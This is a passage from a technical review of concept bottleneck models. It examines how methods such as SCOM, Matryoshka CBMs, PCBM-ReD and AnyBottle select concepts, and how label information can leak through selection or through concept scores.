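A less obvious problem is that CoDEx records a concept as absent whenever the writer did not mention it. Suppose that 100 clips show strikes and 100 show outs, and that the pitch passes through the strike zone in 80 clips of each kind. Whether the pitch passes through the zone then has no information gain. But someone explaining an out has little reason to mention the zone. If writers mention it for all 80 of the strikes but only ten of the outs, the recorded concept has a gain of 0.40 bits. All of that information comes from the writers' choice of what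 to mention. Because they knew the label when they chose, this resembles selection leakage, with people doing the selecting.

Some evidence from another task suggests that people do not often restate the label outright. In *Identifying Self-Disclosures of Use, Misuse and Addiction in Community-based Social Media Posts* (2023), 5.6% of experts' explanations and 8% of novices' contained words that refer to the label, such as "addicted". Counting such words would work less well for baseball, where even "the batter hit the ball" contains the name of a class, and it would not detect selective mentions in either task. The 75.68% accuracy also suggests that the baseball explanations did not usually reveal the label, at least not in the selected phrases.

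A better test would be to have people who had not seen the labels check each clip for the 78 concepts. If a classifier did just as well with their answers, that would show that the concepts capture evidence a viewer can find in the video. Jeyakumar and colleagues ran a small study in which people annotated clips from fixed lists of concepts, but they reported only how long it took. Writing explanations was 24% faster for baseball and 31% faster for the everyday clips.

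They also asked people to choose the best of four explanations for a video's classification. People most often chose the concepts predicted by a version of the model that weights concepts by importance, which received 68% of the choices for baseball and 57% for the everyday clips. Concepts from a version without these weights received 20% and 28%. The remaining choices went to single words and to random sets of common concepts.

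The study shows that people preferred relevant phrases to single words or random phrases. Because the two leading options both used the selected concepts, it does not show whether people would have liked phrases from the full list of 225 any less. It also would not expose label-proxy concepts, since someone who has just been told that the play was a foul would find "it landed in foul territory" a convincing explanation.

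### SCOM: a new set of concepts for every input

SCOM, the selective concept model of Barker and colleagues, trains its classifier on random subsets of the concepts, so the classifier can work with any selection. The classifier receives the scores of the chosen concepts, zeros for the rest, and a mask that marks the hidden concepts.

For each new photograph, SCOM searches for the set of concepts that makes the classifier's prediction least uncertain. The table gives the accuracy on the 200 bird species, with the 112 attributes grouped into 28 concepts. Accuracy with all 28 was 75.3%. The last column gives the same classifier's accuracy with concepts chosen by people.

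| Concepts shown | Backward elimination | Forward selection | Random choice | Chosen by people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22.4% | 16.1% | 4.4% | 0.0% |
| 3 | 71.1% | 46.4% | 26.9% | 18.9% |
| 6 | 75.5% | 62.6% | 55.5% | 42.7% |
| 12 | 75.8% | 65.7% | 71.3% | 53.0% |

Six concepts chosen by backward elimination worked as well as all 28. However, six concepts contain about 24 attributes on average, so they amount to more than six yes-or-no facts. Backward elimination also has to start with all 28 scores for every photograph, so the model must still detect every concept even though a person reads fewer.

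Forward selection did worse than random choice with 12 concepts on birds. It also did slightly worse on a task with 20 celebrities and 40 facial attributes. With 20 attributes, it identified 48.3% of faces, compared with 51.2% for random choice. The celebrity results varied widely between runs, so they are weaker evidence than the result on birds.

A likely reason is how SCOM uses entropy. Barker and colleagues prove that minimising the entropy of a well-trained classifier's predictions is the same as maximising mutual information. But mutual information is an average over all inputs. For a single photograph, low entropy only means that the classifier is confident, and it may still be wrong. Forward selection starts with the single concept that makes the classifier most confident, and cannot remove it later. Backward elimination starts with every concept's score, so its first prediction is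 usually good.

### Whether SCOM's mask can carry the label

SCOM's random training masks stop its classifier from learning a code that links the mask to the class. *From Pixels to Perception* (2025) describes REAL-X, by Jethani and colleagues, as using random masks for the same purpose.

However, the choice of concepts can carry information even without a code. Oosterhuis and colleagues proved that a leak-free selection can depend only on the values it reveals, but both of SCOM's procedures use the values of concepts that they then leave out.

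Suppose that three warning signs each occur in half of all emails, independently of one another, and that an email is fraudulent if it has at least two of them. A classifier that uses only one sign can be right at most 75% of the time. For an email with the first two signs but not the third, backward elimination starts with all three and compares the effect of dropping each. Dropping the third leaves the classifier's probability of fraud at 100%, while dropping the first or second lowers it to 50%. So the procedure drops the third sign and then one of the other two.

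The same happens with every other combination. The selector hides whichever sign disagrees with the majority, so the sign that remains always agrees with it. The classifier is therefore right every time, even though it reports a confidence of only 75% and has learned nothing from the mask.

The celebrity results suggest that something similar happens in practice. A classifier that always saw the same yes-or-no attribute could name only two of the 20 people, so it would be right about 10% of the time if everyone had the same number of photographs. Choosing one attribute at random gave 8.8% accuracy, while backward elimination gave 35.8%. The classifier appears to receive unrounded scores, which can reveal more than a yes or no, but much of the difference probably comes from choosing the most informative attribute for each face. There are 40 attributes with two values each, which gives 80 possible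 messages, enough to distinguish 20 people.

Oosterhuis and colleagues showed that REAL-X also leaks, despite its random masks. *Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding* defines the extra predictive power of explanations that leak as a form of conditional dependence. In *Hide&Seek*, Ellinson, Afshar and Cripps (2026) list leakage among the problems of earlier methods and replace part of each feature's value instead of hiding whole features. They describe their method as free of leakage.

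SCOM's explanations can still be useful. A birdwatcher who says "you can tell by the crown" has also looked at the whole bird first. But the six concepts are best read as highlights, chosen by a model that had seen the other 22, and they may leave out evidence for a different species. The accuracies in the table come from choosing concepts separately for each photograph. Barker and colleagues say that SCOM can also choose one set for a whole dataset, which would remove this kind of leakage.

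Barker and colleagues also tested corrections by replacing predicted concepts with supposedly true values, and found that each correction helped more when the set of concepts was small. For the celebrities, the "true" value was the average of an attribute over all photographs of the same person. If someone wears a hat in 30% of their photographs, the corrected value is 0.3 whether or not the photograph shows a hat. This value describes the person the model is trying to identify rather than the picture. They acknowledge that such corrections are unrealistic, and the gain in accuracy is weak evidence of what a user could achieve by looking at the photograph.

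### Which concepts people choose

Barker and colleagues also collected CUB-Sel, a dataset of 900 human selections. They showed 30 people in the United States 30 bird photographs each and asked them to pick whichever of the 28 concepts they considered relevant for identifying the species. The number of concepts picked varied widely between people and between photographs. When several people saw the same photograph, their selections differed by an average of 9.6 concepts.

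The researchers then gave SCOM's classifier the concepts people had chosen. As the table shows, it did worse with these than with the same number of random concepts. (The zero for one concept may reflect how few people chose only one.) This experiment measured how useful the concepts were to the model, but nobody tested how well the people themselves could identify birds with them.

People often chose "shape" and "bill length", which SCOM rarely selected. They seldom chose "nape colour" or "under-tail colour", and some said they struggled to understand such concepts. The participants were not necessarily bird experts, who might have chosen differently. But for this group, the concepts most informative to the model were often ones they would find hard to check, and a user who does not know where a bird's nape is cannot correct a wrong score for its colour.

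This failure differs from restating the label, because "nape colour" describes a visible part of the bird and is good evidence of the species.

### The Matryoshka model: one fixed order

*Matryoshka Concept Bottleneck Models* ranks the concepts once by mRMR, the score that subtracts redundancy from information gain. One network scores all the concepts, and separate linear classifiers use the first 8, the first 16 and so on. The network and classifiers train together. This avoids selection leakage because the order is the same for every input.

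The paper tests the model on the birds, on a large dataset of things such as animals, fruit and vehicles, and on the celebrity photographs, where the model predicts the label "attractive".

| Concepts used | Birds | Animals and objects | "Attractive" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 40.9% | 7.8% | 79.4% |
| 16 | 63.2% | 14.6% | 79.5% |
| 24 | 70.3% | 22.2% | 79.5% |
| 32 | 71.8% | 35.4% | 79.5% |
| 64 | 73.2% | 67.3% | – |
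| 128 | – | 94.6% | – |
| Largest set | 73.2% (112) | 97.9% (256) | 79.6% (40) |

A short list works well for the birds, but not for the animals and objects, where 32 concepts reach little more than a third of the full accuracy. The highest-ranked concepts for the animals and objects include broad ones, such as "is complete" and "is made of metal", that separate large groups but leave many classes within each group.

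The celebrity column should not count as evidence that eight concepts are enough, because the concepts may have included the label itself, "attractive". If so, accuracy would depend on how well the network could predict "attractive" from a photograph, and adding concepts would hardly change it, which matches the pattern in the table.

For the birds, the paper compares mRMR with a fixed random order, using the F1 score averaged over species. With eight concepts, mRMR scored about 34% and the random order about 3%. With 16, the gap was nearly 40 percentage points. With all 112 concepts, the two were equal. The random order's score depends partly on which concepts came first, so several random orders would have given a better comparison. Still, a gap this wide is unlikely to be luck.

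The published information gains help to explain it. Telling 200 equally common species apart takes 7.64 bits. The gains of the first eight concepts in the ranking add up to about 7.9 bits before allowing for overlap. The gains of eight concepts from the middle of the ranking total just under 5 bits, so those concepts could not separate all the species even without overlap.

### What class-level annotation does to the bird results

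The ranking can also be used to check how the researchers annotated the birds. The first concept has an information gain of 0.6931 nats, which is the maximum for a yes-or-no concept to four decimal places. A concept can reach this value only if half of the photographs have it and it never varies within a species. With about 59 photographs per species, a single exception would have lowered the gain to 0.6927 or less. The concept values must therefore be the same for every bird of a species. Barker and colleagues likewise state that they used class-level annotations for the same 112 attributes.

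With class-level annotation, the labels do not affect a ranking by information gain. They do not affect the mRMR order either, because the redundancy term compares concepts only with each other. In the experiment, concepts that split the birds evenly, with little overlap, worked much better than arbitrary ones, but this cannot show what is gained or lost by using the labels to choose concepts.

Class-level annotation also affects the experiments with corrected concepts. The model identified 88.7% of the birds after a simulated user corrected the first 16 concepts, and 98.5% after 32. The corrections came from the species' annotations, which include the colour of a bird's back even when the bird faces the camera and hides it. A real user could supply that colour only by looking at another photograph or by already knowing the species.

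The paper includes one other order, which ranks concepts by the size of their weights in a classifier trained on all 112. This order was very similar to the mRMR order (rank correlation 0.93), and accuracy improved at almost the same rate with both as the simulated user made corrections. The advantage over a random order is therefore not specific to mutual information. The paper also reports that mRMR selected the same top concepts with five different random seeds. The mRMR calculation has no random step, except perhaps to break ties, so this tests stability only if the data also changed.

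### The paper's checks for leakage

*Matryoshka Concept Bottleneck Models* offers two pieces of evidence that its concept scores do not contain hidden label information. The first is that the network correctly predicted 92.4% of the values of the first eight concepts and 96.3% of the values of all 112.

The rise from 92.4% to 96.3% may have more to do with the concepts than with the network. Concepts later in the ranking are much rarer or much more common than earlier ones. The last has a gain of 0.159 nats, which with class-level annotation means that either about 4% or about 96% of the photographs have it. A network that always gave the more common answer for this concept would be right about 96% of the time.

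High accuracy would not rule out leakage anyway, as the example of emails with greetings showed and as Debole and colleagues also warn.

In a second, stronger check, the researchers trained the network on the concepts first and the classifiers afterwards, so that the concept scores could not adapt to help the classifiers. This version reached 72.1% accuracy with 16 concepts and 73.8% with all 112. The main model, which learned both together, reached 63.2% and 73.2%. Good accuracy therefore did not require training the concepts to help with the task.

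The paper calls this version free of leakage, but it removes only one source of leakage. The network learned from class-level annotations, so it had to give every bird the typical values of its species, including the colours of parts that the photograph does not show. It may do this by recognising the species first. The unrounded scores could then contain information about which species it recognised, although nobody trained it to predict species.

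The result also casts doubt on the paper's explanation of why a separate model trained with only the first 16 concepts reached 65.8%, slightly more than the main model. The paper suggests that the smaller model had more freedom to distort its concepts to help with the task, but the version that could not distort them in this way did better than both models.

### Accuracy and meaning as separate measurements

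These experiments show that a small set of informative concepts can preserve accuracy, at least on some tasks. But accuracy does not depend on the concepts' names, so it does not show that the concepts keep their meaning. For example, if the concept names in the Matryoshka bird ranking are off by one place, as "spatulate" bills suggest, the model identified 73% of the birds even though many of its concepts had the wrong names.

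In AnyBottle, Stammer and colleagues report how consistent each selected concept is, alongside accuracy and the number of concepts. They use the consistency score to tell whether their selection finds better concepts or whether any smaller set would have looked just as good.

Another way to test a selection method is to add irrelevant concepts and see whether it selects them. *Hoeffding Concept Bottleneck Models with Applications to Overhead Images* (2026) describes such a test, in which the researchers built the irrelevant concepts' scores from noise and the original concepts' scores. Ordinary linear bottlenecks selected about half of the irrelevant concepts, while the paper's method, which uses a nonlinear classifier, selected few.

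## Experiments that remove informative concepts or select without labels

Removing the concepts most informative about the label increased measured leakage on bird photographs, and selection that ignored the labels of individual images still let through concepts that name the class. If ranking concepts by their information about the label fills a bottleneck with restatements and artefacts, both changes should make a model's explanations more meaningful.

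### Removing the most informative concepts

In *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models*, Galliamov, Kazmi and colleagues (2026) trained CBMs with a penalty on how much information the concept scores contain about the input, to keep out details that the concepts do not describe. As a stress test, they also trained models on half of the concepts. In one version, they calculated the mutual information between the label and each group of concepts, such as the wing colours, and dropped the groups with the highest values. In the control, they dropped concepts at random.

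They expected that dropping the most informative groups would make leakage-free learning as hard and unrewarding as possible. In the example of 1,000 emails, suppose a filter has only two concepts, "time pressure" and "asks for gift-card codes", and a builder removes "time pressure". Knowing the true value of the remaining concept still leaves 0.970 of the original 1 bit of uncertainty about fraud, so a filter that uses only that value will make many mistakes. If the network learns its concept scores and classifier together, it can avoid some of those mistakes by mixing other evidence of fraud into the gift-card score.

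The table shows the results on birds for a standard CBM, which learns both steps together and passes unrounded scores to the classifier. Oracle impurity compares how well a concept's score and its true value predict the other concepts. Niche impurity measures how well supposedly unrelated scores predict a concept, where 50 means no better than guessing. Lower is better for both measures.

| Model and measure | All concepts | Random half removed | Most informative half removed |
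|---|---|---|---|
| Standard CBM, oracle impurity | 4.7 | 13.0 | 16.3 |
| Standard CBM, niche impurity | 66.3 | 74.2 | 78.4 |
| With the penalty, oracle impurity | 2.0 | 11.0 | 13.3 |
| With the penalty, niche impurity | 62.3 | 71.9 | 72.8 |

The paper does not report how accurately the halved models identified the birds. With all 112 concepts, the standard CBM was right 70.8% of the time, and the penalty raised this to 72.7%.

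All six types of CBM in the experiment had higher impurity on birds after losing the most informative half of their concepts than after losing a random half. But most of the increase came from removing half of the concepts, regardless of which half. For the standard CBM, removing a random half raised oracle impurity by 8.3 points, and removing the most informative half raised it by another 3.3.

The incentive to leak cannot fully explain the rise in oracle impurity either. One of the six model types learns to predict concepts separately from the class, so classification errors never influence its concept scores. Its oracle impurity still rose from 3.8 to 12.3 with random removal and to 14.3 with targeted removal. Part of this increase may come from the measure, which averages over the remaining concepts, and these differ between columns of the table.

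We can also learn little about label-proxy concepts from the bird results. Galliamov and colleagues used class-level annotations, so the removal targeted attributes that divide the species evenly. These attributes are broad, useful evidence rather than restatements of the species. In the emails, the first concept removed would be "phishing attempt". Removing it might also increase leakage, but users would lose only a concept that they couldn't check without first deciding the class.

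The paper repeats the test on 50 kinds of animal and on 32 classes of everyday things. On the animals, the three basic types of CBM had higher niche impurity after random removal than after targeted removal, the opposite of the bird results. However, these figures need an explanation before anyone relies on them. All 72 average scores for the animals are within 0.1 of the corresponding scores for the everyday things, although the images and classes differ and repeated runs often varied by a point or more. Two of the models without the penalty also have the same scores for animals as for birds, to two decimal places.

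In a related experiment, Galliamov and colleagues replaced some bird concepts with noise. They measured accuracy as a simulated user corrected more and more concepts, then averaged it over the whole series of corrections. For the standard CBM, this average was 54.4% with the original concepts, 50.7% with 16 of them replaced and 32.1% with 64 replaced. Replacing a few concepts therefore reduced accuracy only slightly, but the experiment did not compare informative concepts with others.

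The paper does not test top-M selection, which keeps the most informative concepts. A random half usually includes some of these concepts, while the targeted version includes none, so the bird results suggest that top-M selection might lower these impurity scores. Even with lower scores, it could still select concepts that restate the label.

### Discovering concepts before the task

DN-CBM (short for "Discover-then-Name"), which Sukrut Rao and colleagues introduced in 2024, was an early attempt to discover concepts without using the task. It trains a sparse autoencoder on a general collection of web images, names each of the 4,096 features by matching it to words, and then trains a linear classifier on the features with a lasso-style penalty. Only this last step uses the labels.

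*Concepts from Representations* compares several bottlenecks built on the same small version of CLIP. DN-CBM identified 68.4% of the birds, while a linear classifier that used CLIP's image features directly identified 72.1%. The general vocabulary therefore lowered accuracy somewhat on a specialised task, and it is far too long for anyone to read.

The paper's own method, PCBM-ReD, starts with features from a sparse autoencoder trained on images from the task. For each feature, a multimodal language model describes the 20 images that activate the feature most, and another language model generates ten concepts that the descriptions have in common. The second model then rates the concepts from 1 to 10, and the method keeps those rated above 6.

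PCBM-ReD selects from this pool by reconstruction. Let I_i be the list of numbers, or embedding, that CLIP produces for image i, and t_j its embedding of concept j. The method looks for the set of concepts S that minimises

Σ_i min_β ‖I_i − Σ_{j in S} β_ij t_j‖²,

where the weights β_ij say how much of each concept to add to rebuild the image. The method builds the set greedily and skips any concept whose embedding is a weighted sum of those already chosen, so exact duplicates cannot enter the list.

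This formula uses no class labels, but selecting concepts by reconstruction has its own bias. It favors concepts that describe anything that varies between images, including backgrounds. If half of the birds appear in front of water, "water" may help reconstruct their embeddings even though it is poor evidence of the species. PCBM-ReD relies on the language model's ratings to remove such concepts beforehand.

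*Concepts from Representations* compares reconstruction with random choice and with k-means, which groups similar concepts into clusters. Averaged over the bird images and two sets of everyday images, reconstruction gave higher accuracy than both, most clearly when the list of concepts was short. The paper shows this only in a graph, without exact numbers. It does not compare reconstruction with information gain.

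### How the label gets back in

Although PCBM-ReD selects concepts without labels, information about the classes shapes its concept pool. The multimodal model first predicts each bird's species and lists the features that support its prediction, then describes the bird without naming the species. This resembles CoDEx, where people knew the label before they wrote their explanations, except that here the label is the model's prediction. The language model that rates the concepts is also told the task and instructed to favour concepts that distinguish the classes.

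In one of the paper's examples, the three concepts that contributed most to a prediction of "passion flower" include "unique corona structures of Passiflora genus". *Passiflora* is the scientific name for passion flowers, so this concept restates the class. Taking the label out of the selection rule does not remove such concepts if the pool already contains them.

In other examples, the top concepts neither restate the class nor describe it. For a photograph of a Tibetan terrier, they include "a dark brown creature with black and white stripes" and "an animal with a black-tipped tail".

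The method's high accuracy is no better evidence that its concepts are meaningful than it was for the CBM with random letter strings. With a larger version of CLIP, the method averaged 87.0% over 11 datasets, 0.4 percentage points below a linear classifier on the image features. That version represents an image with 768 numbers, so any 768 independent concept embeddings can rebuild every image's embedding exactly. According to the paper's appendix, each image may use at least 650 concepts, so the reconstruction is nearly a copy of the original embedding. This objection is weaker for short lists, where the choice of concepts mattered more.

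In the paper's direct test of the explanations, thirty-nine volunteers rated whether the concepts were visible features, whether they described the image, and whether they had a clear causal link to the predicted class. PCBM-ReD scored higher overall than both LaBo and a version of PCBM-ReD without the language model's ratings, although LaBo did better on food. The volunteers saw only correct predictions, and the study did not include concepts selected at random or by k-means. The study therefore supports how PCBM-ReD creates and filters its concept pool, but it does not test selection by reconstruction.

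### Ranking concepts by average activation

*Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* describes a CBM with two concept layers, one for images and one for text. To classify a photograph, it compares the concepts in the image with the concepts it associates with each class name. This gives a simple way to rank concepts: feed every class name into the text layer and average how strongly each concept responds. For a set of class names 𝒴, the score of concept j is

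s_j = (1/|𝒴|) Σ_y max(0, a_j(y)),

where a_j(y) is the activation of concept j for class name y.

The formula does not use photo labels, but training the text layer does. The formula would also give a high score to a concept that closely resembled many of the class names. An earlier filtering step removes the concepts most similar to a class name, so exact copies of class names should not reach the ranking.

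The bird vocabulary has 370 concepts, which a language model generated from the species names. The table compares three ways of shortening it. "Ranked" and "random" models were retrained on the shorter list, and "pruned" models keep the top-ranked concepts from the full model without retraining.

| Concepts kept | Ranked | Random | Pruned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 38.6% | 10.9% | 10.1% |
| 100 | 48.1% | 24.3% | 18.8% |
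| 200 | 60.2% | 65.5% | 48.6% |
| 300 | 70.7% | 72.4% | 68.4% |
| 370 | 76.5% | – | 76.5% |

With 50 bird concepts, the ranking beat random choice by 27.7 points, a much larger lead than any on ImageNet, a dataset of 1,000 classes. On ImageNet, it led by 4.6 points with 500 concepts and was slightly behind random choice with 3,000. The paper doesn't report the range of results across different random lists, but chance is unlikely to explain a difference as large as the one on birds.

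The ranking did better on birds partly because it tends to choose common concepts. At least one of the top 50 concepts was marked as present in 45% of the bird photographs, compared with 23% for the random 50. Dividing accuracy by these shares gives about 86% for the ranked list and 48% for the random one. The comparison is rough because a model can sometimes classify a photograph with no marked concepts, but it suggests that frequency does not explain the whole advantage. With 200 concepts, the random list covered slightly more photographs than the ranked list and also gave higher accuracy.

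With the same 50 top-ranked concepts, the pruned model reached 10.1% accuracy without retraining and 38.6% with it. Retraining may have improved how the model combines the remaining concepts. It may also have caused concept-score leakage, by adding to their scores label information that the removed concepts had supplied. The paper does not measure how much each effect contributed.

Even the concept annotations contain information about the class. For each training photograph, the researchers used an object detector to look only for concepts listed for the photograph's true class, and recorded all other concepts as absent. If "red beak" were listed for only one species, they would record it as absent from every other species, including those with red beaks.

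On ImageNet, the researchers removed from each image's scores every concept that the detector had not looked for. Accuracy rose from 81.9% to 86.5% because the choice of which concepts to keep depended on the true class. The researchers present this test as a diagnostic, not as a way to use the model. In a separate check, people found that 73% of a sample of strongly activated concepts that the detector had not looked for were present in the image.

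The paper also tests whether concepts match their names. For each of 60 randomly chosen bird concepts, GPT-4o received the concept's name, a group of photographs that strongly activated the concept, and a random group of photographs. It picked the strongly activating group 77% of the time, compared with 50% expected from guessing. This is some evidence that the names are meaningful, but the concepts came from the full vocabulary, so the test does not show whether ranked concepts match their names better than random ones.

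### Selecting concepts to match a teacher

AnyBottle, which Stammer and colleagues published in October 2026, replaces the labels in its selection score with the outputs of an opaque classifier, called the teacher. It trains the teacher on the labels first, then builds a list of concepts in rounds:

1. Fit a weighted sum of the selected concepts to the teacher's outputs, and calculate the residual, which is the part of those outputs the sum fails to explain.
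2. Find the inputs with the largest residuals, and locate the parts of each input that matter to the teacher but not to the current bottleneck.
3. Make a shortlist of concepts that are active in those parts.
4. Add the concept on the shortlist that best explains the residual, retrain the bottleneck's classifier, and repeat.

For a concept with activations c_j over all inputs and a residual R, the score in step 4 is essentially ‖c_jᵀR‖ / ‖c_j‖. It is high if the concept tends to be active on inputs where the teacher's outputs are higher, or lower, than predicted from the current list.

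Suppose a teacher gives emails A, B, C and D fraud scores of 0.9, 0.7, 0.3 and 0.1. A and C are fraudulent, but the teacher has learned to associate fraud with a footer that appears in A and B. The average score is 0.5, so before any concepts have been selected, the residuals are 0.4, 0.2, −0.2 and −0.4. The footer scores (0.4 + 0.2)/√2, or about 0.42. "Phishing attempt", which is true of A and C, scores (0.4 − 0.2)/√2, or about 0.14.

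AnyBottle would therefore choose the footer. Selecting by information gain would give "phishing attempt", which has a gain of 1 bit, while the footer has none. Neither concept gives a user real evidence of fraud. Following a teacher means selecting concepts that predict the teacher's output instead of the label, and a concept that predicts either one can be an artefact.

Stammer and colleagues concede that AnyBottle copies such shortcuts. They argue that a short list of concepts makes the shortcuts easier for a person to find, which is plausible, but they do not test this with a teacher that has a known shortcut. One of the concepts selected for classifying skin lesions is "thin dark body hairs on pale skin". Hair is not part of a lesion, so this could be a shortcut, although the paper does not establish how much the classifier relies on it.

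### What teacher-guided selection changes

Stammer and colleagues compared AnyBottle with random selection from the same pools on six image datasets. The full method used 145 concepts on average and was 0.4 percentage points less accurate than the teacher. Random selection used 231 and was 2.1 points less accurate.

Nearly all of this difference in accuracy came from the skin lesions, where AnyBottle fell 2.2 points short of the teacher and random selection fell 11.7 short. On the other five datasets, both methods came within 0.2 points of the teacher on average, and AnyBottle's main benefit was a shorter list of concepts. For ten easily distinguished classes, including chainsaws and golf balls, AnyBottle needed 34 concepts, compared with 185 for random selection.

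AnyBottle's concepts were also more consistent on all six datasets, meaning that the image regions that most activated each concept were more alike. This makes concepts easier to name, but it does not rule out label proxies. A feature that responds only to golf balls would be very consistent, but would duplicate the label if "golf ball" were one of the classes. For four of the six datasets, AnyBottle starts with one concept chosen for each class, which makes it more likely to include such features.

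Some of the selected concepts are clearly useful. One describes a toothed chain, which helps identify a chainsaw and which a person can look for in the photograph. Another was automatically named "gas-station fuel nozzle / car fuel-filler inlet", but it also responds to chainsaw handles. Gas pumps are one of the classes, so the name makes the concept sound more like a label proxy than it is. Someone checking the list needs to look at the images as well as the names.

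The choice of teacher can greatly affect accuracy. In one experiment on news articles, the teacher was a small language model that answered a question about each article's topic. AnyBottle selected 30 features and classified 70.5% of the articles correctly, just above the teacher's accuracy. A linear classifier that used all 9,710 active features reached 88.3%. On sentences from medical abstracts, AnyBottle reached 43.8% with 23 features, while the linear classifier reached 70.9% with 7,853. One likely reason for the gap is that AnyBottle can stop adding concepts once it comes close to the teacher's accuracy, so it may stop too early if the teacher is weak.

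Labels also influence AnyBottle after the teacher has learned from them. The method uses the true class to locate the important parts of each input, trains the final classifier on the labels, and keeps the list with the best validation accuracy. It therefore reduces the direct role of labels in scoring concepts, but the selection still depends on them.

Stammer and colleagues argue that leakage is limited because each concept has a single nonnegative score, but they do not measure the leakage. A single unrounded score can still contain a lot of other information, as in the example of emails with greetings. When they used only yes-or-no scores, AnyBottle needed more concepts on every image dataset. On the ten easy classes, it needed 90 instead of 34. The strength of a concept's activation evidently helps the classifier, but the experiment does not show whether it describes the concept or leaks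 other information about the class.

### Learning features from a language model's decisions

*Unveiling Decision-Making in LLMs for Text Classification* (Le Bail, Dentan and colleagues, 2025) also replaces the labels with a model's decisions, but uses those decisions to create the features. Its method, ClassifSAE, starts with a language model that has already learned a classification task. For each text, it records the model's internal activity and predicted class.

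ClassifSAE then trains a sparse autoencoder to reconstruct the internal activity. At the same time, it trains a small classifier to reproduce the language model's predictions from only some of the autoencoder's features. This encourages the autoencoder to put information relevant to the decision into those features and other information into the rest.

The purpose is to explain the language model, so the explanation should reproduce its mistakes. If the model classifies an article as "sports" because of a newspaper's name, a faithful explanation should include that name. But the name would be a poor choice for a bottleneck meant to give people evidence about the article's topic.

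Training features to predict a decision could also produce features that just restate it. ClassifSAE includes a penalty that may help to prevent this. Le Bail and colleagues found that some features were active for a very large share of the texts and closely correlated with each other, so they added the penalty to try to keep each feature's activation rate below a chosen maximum. With four equally common topics, a maximum below 25% would discourage any one feature from being active for all the texts on a topic, though several features could still cover the topic together.

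They test whether a feature influences the language model by removing it and checking whether the prediction changes. They report the effect both over all texts and over only those where the feature is active. The two figures can differ widely for rare concepts. If removing gift-card codes changed the decision for 30 of the 40 emails that mention them, the effect would be 75% among those emails but 3% over all 1,000 emails.

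The measure of meaning is how similar the texts that activate a feature are to each other, as calculated by a separate language model. This offers some protection against features that restate a broad class. A feature active for every sports article would score no higher than the average similarity between sports articles, while a feature specific to tennis could score higher. If the classes are narrow, a feature that restates the label could still score well.

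Le Bail and colleagues report that, across seven language models and four datasets, ClassifSAE produced more coherent features than four other extraction methods and had the second-strongest influence on predictions. HI-Concept, which trains concepts for their causal effect, took up to six times as long to train. They describe the results as a trade-off between influence and interpretability. The features that matter most to a decision are not necessarily the easiest to understand, which is also a reason not to rely on information gain alone.

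### Comparing the designs

The table summarises how each design chooses concepts and what its experiments measured.

| Design | What guides selection | Control | Accuracy | Measure of meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removal test by Galliamov and colleagues | Mutual information, with the highest-ranked groups removed | Removing a random half | Not reported for the halved lists | None, but two impurity scores |
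| PCBM-ReD | Reconstruction of image embeddings | Random choice and k-means | 84.8% on birds with the larger CLIP model; the comparison with controls is only in a graph | Ratings by 39 people, but not for the controls |
| Multimodal CBM | Average activation by class names | Random choice | 38.6% with 50 bird concepts, against 10.9% for random choice | GPT-4o check of 60 concepts from the full list |
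| DN-CBM | No selection before the classifier | No selection to compare | 68.4% on birds with the smaller CLIP model | Image consistency, in AnyBottle's experiments |
| AnyBottle | Differences from a teacher's outputs | Random choice | 0.4 points below the teacher, against 2.1 for random choice | Consistency, for both AnyBottle and random choice |
| ClassifSAE | A language model's predictions | Four other extraction methods | Tests agreement with the language model | Similarity of the texts that activate each feature |

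None of these six designs compares information gain with a label-free rule on the same pool of concepts and also measures leakage. The removal test comes closest, since it ranks one pool by mutual information and reports impurity scores. But its control is random removal, and it trains models on the concepts that top-M selection would discard. AnyBottle's comparison with random selection measures accuracy and consistency but not leakage, and it does not include selection by information gain.

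## Controlled tests for hidden label information in concept scores

A model can correctly judge whether each email puts the reader under time pressure while its "time pressure" score also carries other information to the classifier. Neither class accuracy nor concept accuracy reveals this. Researchers test for it by controlling something that is uncertain in ordinary data. Some build synthetic inputs where they know every concept and the exact rule that sets the class. Others make the concepts meaningless and measure how accurate the classifier remains. A third approach compares how much information about the label the scores contain with how much the true concept values contain.

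These tests are fairly good at finding concept-score leakage. They are much weaker against label-proxy concepts, which pass most of them with full marks.

### Robots with known concepts

Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring What Matters*, generated pictures of fictional robots of two types, Glorps and Drents. The 7,680 different robots vary in nine body parts, such as the head, which can be square or round. The researchers chose the rule that determines a robot's type from its body parts, so they know which concepts matter. They trained a CBM on five concept lists and measured its accuracy before and after a simulated user corrected its uncertain concepts.

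| Concept list | Before corrections | After corrections |
|---|---|---|
| The seven concepts in the rule | 84.5% | 92.0% |
| Concepts people would list from a sample of robots | 77.6% | 85.7% |
| The same list, annotated by CLIP | 71.9% | 53.6% |
| Concepts chosen by a language model | 72.7% | 64.1% |
| Single words ranked by CLIP | 74.2% | 68.4% |

With the last three lists, correcting the model's concept scores lowered its accuracy. To find out why, the researchers rounded each of the model's original scores to 0 or 1 and used the rounded scores for classification. A score of 0.8 became 1, for example, so the predictions of which concepts were present did not change. Accuracy still fell by a similar amount. The model had been relying on information in the exact scores that was unrelated to whether it predicted a concept was present.

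More flexible architectures can also lose accuracy when their concepts are corrected. With the language model's list, the accuracy of an energy-based CBM, which learns concepts and classes jointly, fell from 84.5% to 67.6% after at most one correction per robot. A concept embedding model (CEM), which represents each concept by a list of numbers instead of a single score, stayed at about 85%. But only about 5% of robots needed a correction in the CEM, so the test could hardly have lowered its accuracy.

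The robots also show a failure distinct from leakage. The concept list that people would write covers only the six foot shapes in the training pictures, but 40% of the test robots have other foot shapes. Even with every concept corrected, the CBM classified 77% of those robots correctly, compared with 92% of the rest. The CEM did encode the missing foot shape, because a separate classifier trained on those robots could recover it with 99% accuracy. But the CEM's own classifier had never seen such robots and made little use of it. The measures below therefore count information in a concept's representation whether or not it helps the prediction.

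### Measuring the excess information

Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, turn concept-score leakage into a number for each concept. Concepts-task leakage (CTL) is

CTL_i = max(0, [I(Ĉ_i;Y) − I(C_i;Y)] / H(Y)),

where Ĉ_i is the model's score for concept i and C_i the true value. Dividing by H(Y) expresses the excess as a share of the label's entropy. If the score has less information than the true value, CTL is zero, because that indicates poor detection and not leakage. A model's CTL is the average over its concepts.

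The table applies this to four email concepts. The label has an entropy of 1 bit. The greeting and its scores come from the earlier example, and the score gains for the next two concepts are invented.

| Concept | Gain from true value (bits) | Gain from score (bits) | CTL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opens with a greeting | 0 | 1 | 1 |
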